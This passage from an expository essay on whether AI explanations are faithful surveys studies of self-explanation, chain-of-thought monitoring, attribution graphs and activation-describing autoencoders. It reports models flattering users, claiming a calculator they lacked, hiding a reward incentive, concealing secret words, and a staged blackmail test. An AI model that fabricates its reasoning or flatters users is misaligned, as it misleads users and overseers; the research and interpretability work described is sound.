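*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied a version of this test by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For the Gemma models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, even when the other model was stronger, whereas most of Nisbett and Wilson's participants did no better than outsiders. But the substitutes achieved about 90% of the gain, although the models that wrote them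 had no knowledge of how the original model had decided. Most of the explanations' usefulness therefore comes from general good sense about the question, and a little comes from self-knowledge.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that turned up in real conversations. For example, in 26 of 30 responses about a short piece of code, Gemma-3-27B claimed that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned 2 to 11. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the names had caused most of the errors.

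Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of experiments like this and trained two small models to predict the results. Each model learned from experiments on itself and, separately, from experiments on the other. A model with private access to its own workings should have predicted itself better than the other model could after the same training, but neither did.

The two findings are compatible. One is about written explanations of routine judgments, mostly by large models, and the other is about small models' yes-or-no predictions about behaviour that the researchers chose because it was surprising. Together, they suggest that any special self-knowledge models have is slight, and unreliable when a model does something strange.

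A model can also explain an answer by showing what would have changed it, as Wachter and colleagues recommended for lenders. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models make small edits to a film review or a pair of sentences so that their own verdict would flip, then gave them the edited text to judge. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the verdict flipped.

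This result may show less self-knowledge than it seems to. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would flip any competent reader's verdict, so a model could pass the test just by understanding film reviews. A more telling result came when the instructions had the models pick out the key evidence before editing. Their edits then matched human reasons more closely but flipped the verdict less often, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

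All these tests check which facts affected an answer, but they can't show whether the model followed the steps it described. Studies of networks' internals have found a model adding two numbers by one method and describing another.

### Training models to mention what changed the answer

If models are poor at reporting what influenced them, developers might train them to do better. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, built a reward for this. They insert something into a question, such as the word "secretly" in a story about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. In their illustration, the model first answers that Jordan wants to help. With "secretly" added, it answers that he wants to take the credit. The explanation should now mention the word, because the word changed the answer. The rule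 for the reward is:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The insertion changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The insertion didn't change the answer | 0 | 1 |

The training closes the loophole in the hint test because the insertion changed the answer in only half of the training examples. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore earns only half of the possible reward.

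Cheah and colleagues trained two models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each with about eight billion weights. They measured the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 1 would be perfect. For inserted words, training raised the correlation to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For opinions, such as a line stating that the user's teacher believes the answer is A, it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on types of question not used in training.

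Training on one kind of influence helped little with another. After training on single words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, while Qwen showed no transfer. Neither model showed useful transfer from opinions to words.

A comparison within the same study separates knowing about an influence from disclosing it. Some models learned only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at it, yet when they had to explain the same answers in their own words, they often wrote that the insertion had made no difference. (The paper prints identical scores for the two kinds of training on opinions, so one set may be a slip.)

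These results are relevant to Sarkar's argument because the models wrote their explanations after the decision, in a separate run. The second run had no record of the first run's calculations, but it used the same network on the same question. Training could teach that network what tends to influence its decisions without introspection.

Cheah and colleagues point out a serious gap in their experiment. Before training, they recorded which insertions changed the models' answers, but they didn't update the record as the models changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training that changed the models' decisions to fit the old record, when the aim was to change the explanations to fit the decisions. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence.

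Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied the reasoning that comes before the answer and used much larger models. They rewarded a model's chain of thought if it enabled a second model to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. On one set of logic questions, a monitor that read the reasoning initially caught 12% of the cases in which a hint decided the answer. After the model was trained, the monitor caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Merely instructing the models to reason faithfully worked much less well. The training usually lowered accuracy by only a point or two.

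In one of their examples, a woman has eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and the prompt includes a line stating that the user thinks this was fine. Before training, the model reasoned that eating it was a minor matter and answered that she had done nothing unacceptable. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer the other way, but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The verdict was the same, but the explanation was now faithful because it disclosed that the model was flattering the user.

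The training helped mostly with hints. For ordinary variations on a question, it improved prediction by only about two points, and on one general-knowledge test it didn't help at all. It also did little for hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

Broader training material may help. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on their varied experiments, the models got better at predicting their own behaviour in new kinds of conversation, and even on hint tests that the training hadn't included. Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The full explanations a lender would want remain unreliable.

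### Doubts about the measurements

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests can measure the faithfulness of self-explanations at all. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. So if the answer changes after researchers alter a fact in the prompt, that fact need not have played a part in the reasoning. A model may also keep its answer after the facts it cited are removed. For example, models still label a review as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling.

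Careful experiments can deal with the first two problems. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. A tester who suspects that a postcode decided a loan application could also make a few trivial edits of the same size. If those change the decision as often as changing the postcode does, the model is unstable, and no simple explanation of its decision will be faithful.

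The third, harder problem is that the model may have relied on the cited words while they were there and used something else once they were deleted. Deleting them would then make no difference, and Herrewijnen and colleagues allow that one could conclude from this that the explanation was unfaithful. Similarly, a bank might refuse an applicant for her debts but, if she had none, refuse her for her short employment. Clearing her debts wouldn't change the decision, but "because of your debts" could still be the true reason for the first refusal.

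Two published measures of faithfulness can also disagree substantially about which of a model's explanations are most faithful, as Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026). A developer who reports a single faithfulness score is in effect choosing to look for only one kind of failure.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people act well, for instance by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their approach still requires faithfulness and makes the problem of measuring it more pressing.

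### Written reasoning as a compromise

A chain of thought seems a promising way out of the dilemma because it is written in ordinary words before the decision and can be part of the cause. The critics assumed that any readable account of a decision has to come from a separate process, and a chain of thought is at least a partial exception. Between one word and the next, the network still does arithmetic that nobody can read, but it writes some of its intermediate results in English.

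How well this compromise works depends on the reader's purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that watching a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, though researchers worry that changes in training could remove this advantage. A monitor can tolerate omissions, because one incriminating sentence is enough to raise an alarm. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs the decisive factor, and if the reasoning omits it, the rest may lead her to fix the wrong thing.

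The bank can check the reasoning by changing details of the application and rerunning it, just as it could check SHAP scores. Because a language model's answers vary, the bank would need to run each change several times. It should also test factors that the reasoning doesn't mention, such as the postcode. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full automated investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs one or two dollars. That is too expensive for every chatbot message, but tiny compared with the value of a mortgage. The bank would also have to keep the chain of thought and show the applicant the relevant part, since the final answer usually omits it.

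This compromise works only while models need to write their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model that does this can explain its answer in words only after reaching it.

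## Evidence from reading and altering the network's internal states

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. The researchers found a different method from the one the model described when asked how it got 95. The model answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Few people would doubt this explanation, because schools teach addition this way.

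The network added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One path estimated the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other found only the last digit, 5, by looking up the final digits 6 and 9 in what amounts to a memorised addition table. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers found the same paths in the bare sum and in the conversation where Claude explained itself. They think Claude's explanation doesn't match how it adds because it learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and it learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until the answers were right, but nothing in the training made the explanation match the method.

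Counterfactual tests on the inputs would not have caught this. If someone changes 59 to 58, carrying the 1 gives 94, as will any model that adds correctly. Claude's explanation names the right inputs and justifies the answer well. It is wrong only about the steps in between, and finding that out requires looking inside the network.

### How attribution graphs work

It is hard to work out a network's steps from single neurons because each one typically has several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for parts of Claude, in which 30 million artificial units called features replace the neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a familiar concept, such as Texas. To label a feature, the researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly. For the addition features, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and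 plotted which sums activated each feature.

For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They draw this as an attribution graph, with arrows running from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. They remove the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers return to the original model, suppress or replace some features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas activating Texas, and Texas helping to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is a counterfactual test of an intermediate step, which nobody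 can perform by editing the prompt alone. (The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a memorised shortcut as well.)

A similar experiment tested the addition features on a journal citation. When Claude predicts the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, it in effect adds 36 to 1959, and the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" becomes active. Replacing that feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature does what its label describes, but it supports the account of 36 + 59 only indirectly, because the experiment used a citation.

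Features can also work across languages. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for smallness with features for heat taken from an English prompt. In all three languages, Claude gave the opposite of "hot".

These results weaken the critics' first premise, that a network computes with numbers that have no human-readable meaning. The premise seems right for most single neurons, but some larger patterns in Claude correspond to human concepts, and altering them changes Claude's answers in the way those concepts would suggest.

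### A real square root and two invented cosines

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to check Claude's written reasoning against its internal computation. In one problem, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its chain of thought said, so the explanation was faithful in that respect.

Another problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Claude seems to have guessed. The researchers say it may have done some computation their method missed, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

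In the other version, the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. The problem's last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, Claude divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine it had calculated. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning reached the new number. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion made Claude hesitate, but it still gave the right answer.

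Anyone who can rerun the model could discover that the user's number was driving the answer by changing that number, as in the hint tests. The graph also shows how the number influenced the answer. The researchers report suppressing features only for the cosine problem with a suggested answer. Their account of the imaginary calculator is less well supported because it rests on the graph alone.

### What the graphs miss

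The examples are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured only a small fraction of what Claude had done. They could not explain why Claude paid attention to the user's suggested answer, because the method takes as given which earlier words the network draws on. The substitute can also reach the same output as Claude by steps Claude never took.

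The work takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). A bank might spend that long on one disputed mortgage, but not on every refusal, and it would have to warn the applicant that the attempt would probably fail.

### Turning activations into sentences

A newer method replaces most of this labour with two more neural networks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it in May 2026. It works as follows:

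1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation, *h*, at one layer and one word (or part of a word).
2. A "verbaliser", which is an adapted copy of the model, receives *h* where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description of it, *z*.
3. A "reconstructor", made from the layers of another copy up to the one under study, reads only *z* and tries to produce *h* again.
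4. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

The quantity that training reduces is

*L* = E[ ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖² ]

Here R(*z*) is the reconstruction, the double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers, and E takes the average over many activations and descriptions. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

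where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always answered *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Before this training, both copies learn from summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would represent internally at that point in a text. That alone brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and full training raises it to 0.6–0.8, so a fifth to two-fifths of the variation is still lost when passing through English.

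The formula doesn't require *z* to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers' text became garbled while their scores went up. The initial training and a penalty for straying from its style keep the descriptions in English.

To check that the descriptions have something to do with the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before it had written a word of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation:

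*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit". But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have merely pushed that word into the network. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions included a line offering a reward for even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made Claude much more likely to answer with an odd number, although the edit contained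 no number. The setting is fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce Claude's original behaviour through its public interface.

The method also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

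But many details in the descriptions are false. The descriptions for the couplet included an introductory line that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that statements were also right more often when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

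### Identifying an activation without describing it

In October, Šekrst and Geld (2026) published a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description that leads to a good reconstruction must contain enough information to identify the activation, but what it also says about the activation's role can be false.

The invented lender illustrates this. For the applicant who earns 30,000 and lives in postcode A, the network's activation is (1, 2.5). One description might be "earns 30,000 in postcode A, refused because of her income", and another "earns 30,000 in postcode A, refused because of her postcode". A reconstructor could calculate (1, 2.5) from either, because the income and postcode determine both numbers. Both descriptions would get a perfect score, although the first gives the wrong reason for her refusal.

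Šekrst and Geld contrast this with the Dallas experiment. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how Texas entered into the answer. A reconstructor that needed only to recover "Texas" could succeed with either description, so its success would not show which was the better explanation. Swapping Texas for California in the original model tests how Texas contributed to the answer.

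Their argument is sound, and it applies however high the score gets. The method's inventors had conceded much of it, since they acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness and they support each case study with other evidence. Šekrst and Geld reply that such evidence is often missing where people most want to use the tool. For example, in a staged test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but the tool's descriptions referred to a "constructed scenario". Such signs became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. This would be expected whether the model suspected a test or the activation only reflected artificial wording.

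Šekrst and Geld propose that developers print the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from the part about its role, and treat the claim about its role as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. They would require that confirmation for audits. They also suggest a simple first test, in which an engineer edits the claim and runs both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, as with the two descriptions of the loan applicant, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, she can use the difference to steer the model, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model's behaviour fits the claim.

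The critique may overstate how often the descriptions identify the activation well. In an earlier study, one verbaliser's good scores depended mostly on the general subject of the text.

### Three attempts at a remedy

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Dingeto took descriptions written by one of the publicly released verbalisers and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstruction should have got worse if the reconstructor had been using the claim, but it did so for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the test missed many details that really were in the activation. Still, paraphrasing the whole text did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words ruined it, so the reconstruction depended mostly on the overall subject.

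Dingeto then built an artificial setting in which the true content of every activation was known. In this setting, the two networks developed private codes. The verbaliser wrote false phrases that its partner had learned to interpret but a separately trained reconstructor couldn't use. Dingeto's remedy was to train the model under study so that certain facts, which must be chosen in advance, stay easy to read from its activations. New verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial setting. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, they did so 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training.

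The September remedy changes what the training rewards. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that the usual score ignores some useful information. With activations scaled to length 1, the best loss that any reconstructor can achieve for a given description is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Imagine an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out east and west has halved the possibilities, but north and south still average to zero, so it earns no more than an empty page would. Their version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation. A blurred arrow might be north or east, and the description now helps to decide between them, so it earns a reward.

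To measure the effect, the researchers had another language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text the model under study had been reading. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Model under study | Anthropic's released version | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
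| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Not released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most of its claims still lack support. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a standard description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Even with the wrong names, such a description conveys that the passage is about somebody's real name. Using only the released descriptions, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

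These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, because the judge compared them with the text instead. The claim that Opus 4.6 took its user for a Russian speaker would have counted as unsupported, since little in the prompt suggested it, but it pointed directly to the fault. Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims became more common as standard training continued, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported a roughly constant rate for Claude.

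The November remedy trains the verbaliser to make fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers of the small model Qwen3-8B, along with a blend of activations from earlier words. They then added a short final training phase in which a Claude model judged the verbaliser's claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. Claims that the judge could check became substantially more accurate. Using the judge throughout training worked badly because the verbaliser avoided errors by writing vague descriptions.

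The judge's instructions limit how far this answers Šekrst and Geld. Under them, the judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims it could not check, including those about "the model's inner state", so the remedy does not directly affect claims about why the model did something.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, and none of the remedies raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar finding from *Would this change your answer?*, that these descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a change to a prompt would affect a model. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better verbalisers won't help a refused applicant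 learn what would have got her the loan.

### Asking an activation a question

An "activation oracle" is a language model that takes activations along with a question in plain English, such as whether the text was positive. This lets the user choose what the answer covers, which a verbaliser does not. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the point the activations came from.

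They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. One group of models hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting a model's internals. Since the word wasn't in the text, the oracle must have got it from the activations. Although the oracle usually failed, this is good evidence that such tools can recover information that a model does not disclose.

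The question put to an oracle suggests what kind of answer would be plausible, a weakness that verbalisers partly avoid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles using a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten points. One oracle read the activations of a model that had been asked about bypassing electronic locks, and made up an account of why brand names are easy to remember. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people answer "why?".

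### Models trained to explain their own computations

Developers can also train a model to report the results of experiments on itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a line such as "Hint: B" from a question and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed, and to what. They also replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence, for example giving it the activation for Rome while it completed "Paris is the capital of". Then they trained language models to predict the outcomes. The percentages show how many predictions were exactly correct.

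| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing an activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has "privileged access" to its own workings, meaning it can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can learn to explain it. It also learns from much less data. On a related task, describing which texts activate a given feature, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training examples.

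Their results can be explained without introspection. When the task was to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, its older relative Llama-3-8B did just as well (77.0 against 76.2 out of 100, a difference within the margin of error). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a conversion between the two models' activations. The advantage seems to come from having a similar internal format, which a close relative also has. If Llama-3.1-8B had been observing its own decisions, it should have done better than its relative.

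Qwen's large advantage with hints may have an even simpler explanation, which is that a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. This requires no record of how Qwen made the original decision. The predicting model is also a retrained copy, while the model it explains is unchanged. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage for surprising behaviour, so any privileged access depends heavily on the task.

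Verbalisers raise a similar doubt. Lek and colleagues cite work by Millicent Li and others which found that descriptions of activations can reflect information already stored in the verbaliser. If an activation represents Dallas, a verbaliser might mention Texas because of its own stored information, whether or not the model under study had derived Texas from Dallas.

A refused applicant needn't care whether an accurate explanation comes from introspection. But the 83.4% score covers only one kind of hint, the same kind used in training. Li and colleagues warn that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

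### Whether another network solves the problem

The critics expected any readable account to need a separate process. Verbalisers and oracles are such processes, but they are also neural networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbaliser a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to write a particular phrase. Someone who believes its output without checking it is therefore relying on a second opaque network to explain the first.

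Intervening on the original model avoids this problem. If an engineer edits a description, steers the model with the resulting difference and gets the behaviour that the edit predicts, the evidence comes from the model under study, and how the verbaliser arrived at the description matters much less. Attribution graphs have the same advantage, and their parts are easier to inspect. The Dallas experiment gives a short account of a real intermediate step, so the dilemma doesn't hold for every decision of a large network, though nobody yet has such an account for most decisions.

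A bank can check whether its model uses postcodes by changing the postcode and rerunning the application, so these tools would add little there. They are more useful when no single change to the application would test the suspicion. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at naming a writer's first language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's English essay. A lender's model might likewise infer from a covering letter that an applicant is an immigrant, though no field on the form records it. A verbaliser could alert an auditor to this, and the auditor could then suppress the inference and see whether the decision changes.

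The applicant can't do any of this herself. She would need the activations of the bank's model, which she will not get, and a verbaliser for that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that most of the training for one 27-billion-weight model took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. The verbaliser then writes about 500 words or word fragments for every activation it reads, so it would produce some five million for a transcript of 10,000 words or fragments. Anyone can try the method on several open models through a public website, but that doesn't help with a decision a bank has already made with a private one. If the bank sent her the raw descriptions, she would find true themes mixed with invented names and quotations, and she couldn't run the experiments that tell them apart.

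## Accuracy comparisons between black boxes and simple interpretable models

If a lender uses a model that people can follow instead of a neural network, the calculation that decides an application is also the explanation. Rudin recommends such models and calls it a myth that they must be less accurate. Comparisons with the black boxes of the 2010s mostly support her, but some recent networks are considerably more accurate than simple models, even on the kind of data she has in mind.

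### How simple models decide

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits a person decides her case. An algorithm called CORELS learned this list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
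3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts that a 22-year-old with two prior offences will be arrested. Anyone reading it can see that the prediction would change if he were 24 or had only one prior offence. They can also see that a 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a worse prediction than a woman of the same age, and can object to that.

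CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS includes a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have written such systems by hand for decades, and an algorithm called RiskSLIM can learn them from data. RiskSLIM can assign each fact any whole number of points from −10 to 10, but one system it produced to predict rearrest uses only five facts, each worth 1 or −1.

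A generalised additive model is more flexible because it gives each input its own curve:

*y* = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting score, and each *f* turns one input into a contribution that can rise, fall or level off as the input grows. The invented lender could use such a model in place of its network. For incomes of 20,000 or more, it could use the equation that LIME found, which starts with 1 point, adds 0.5 for each 10,000 of income and subtracts 4 for postcode A. The applicant who earns 30,000 in postcode A gets

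1 + 1.5 − 4 = −1.5

which is exactly what the network gave her. The lender requires more than 1, so it can truthfully tell her that her postcode cost her 4 points and that she would have got the loan without that deduction.

At incomes below 20,000, separate contributions from income and postcode can't reproduce the network's score, because the effect of postcode depends on income. Postcode A lowers the score by 2.5 points at an income of 10,000 and by 4 points at 20,000. An additive model can handle this with an extra term for income and postcode together, which can be shown as a coloured chart. Researchers call models with such terms GA²Ms. One widely tested version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds its curves and charts from many small decision trees.

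### Evidence that simple models lose little

On the Florida data, the CORELS list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each defendant and so gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they enter 1% of those facts wrongly, the chance of at least one error on a defendant's form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. But this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it.

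A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides a better test. The American company FICO invited entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead. It won a prize, and Rudin reports that it was as accurate as the black boxes. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the organisers had thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on this data.

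FICO might have expected the result, because Bruce Hoadley, a researcher who designed credit scores there, had reported something similar in 2001. The statistician Leo Breiman had argued that accurate prediction generally requires complex models, and Hoadley replied that his additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is the norm.

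Larger comparisons have mostly found similar results. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

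The widest survey is *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), which covers 143 papers and 430 datasets. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, and reached no clear verdict on most of the rest. Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores and found that neither method consistently performed better, though networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs.

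The networks were very small, however. Only 35% of the datasets came with enough detail to count the network's parameters, and among those the median was 21. That is closer to the size of the invented lender's network than to any model a large bank would now consider powerful. The survey is good evidence that scientists with a dataset of median size, 1,400 observations and seven inputs, have little reason to use a neural network, but it can't show what happens when the network is much larger.

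### The pneumonia model

Accuracy scores also don't measure how easily people can spot misleading patterns in a model, which is an important advantage of readable models. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Weld and Bansal describe how one of its 56 terms *lowered* a patient's predicted risk if they had a history of asthma. Doctors know that asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous. Fewer asthma patients had died, probably because they received prompt and aggressive treatment.

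The model's explanation was faithful, because asthma did reduce its risk score. But a hospital that relied on the score could have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who hadn't yet had that treatment. Because the term was visible, doctors could recognise the problem and set the term to zero. They could also retrain the model with an added input that recorded whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient.

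A neural network could have learned the same pattern from the same records. Its test scores wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the test patients had received the same treatment as the others. Removing the asthma term might make a model look less accurate on those records, although the model would be safer to use. A comparison that counts only correct predictions would then favour the more dangerous model.

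Rudin describes a similar case, predicting electrical failures under New York's streets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But readable models helped her team and the power company's engineers find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a strong argument for building a readable model first, but less clearly one for deploying it, because a black box could also learn from the corrected data.

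### Why a simple model might be just as good

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the "Rashomon set" as all the models whose error on the training data falls below some threshold. If the threshold is slightly above the lowest error that any model achieves, the set is

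{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε }

where *F* is the full range of models under consideration and ε is the extra error people will tolerate.

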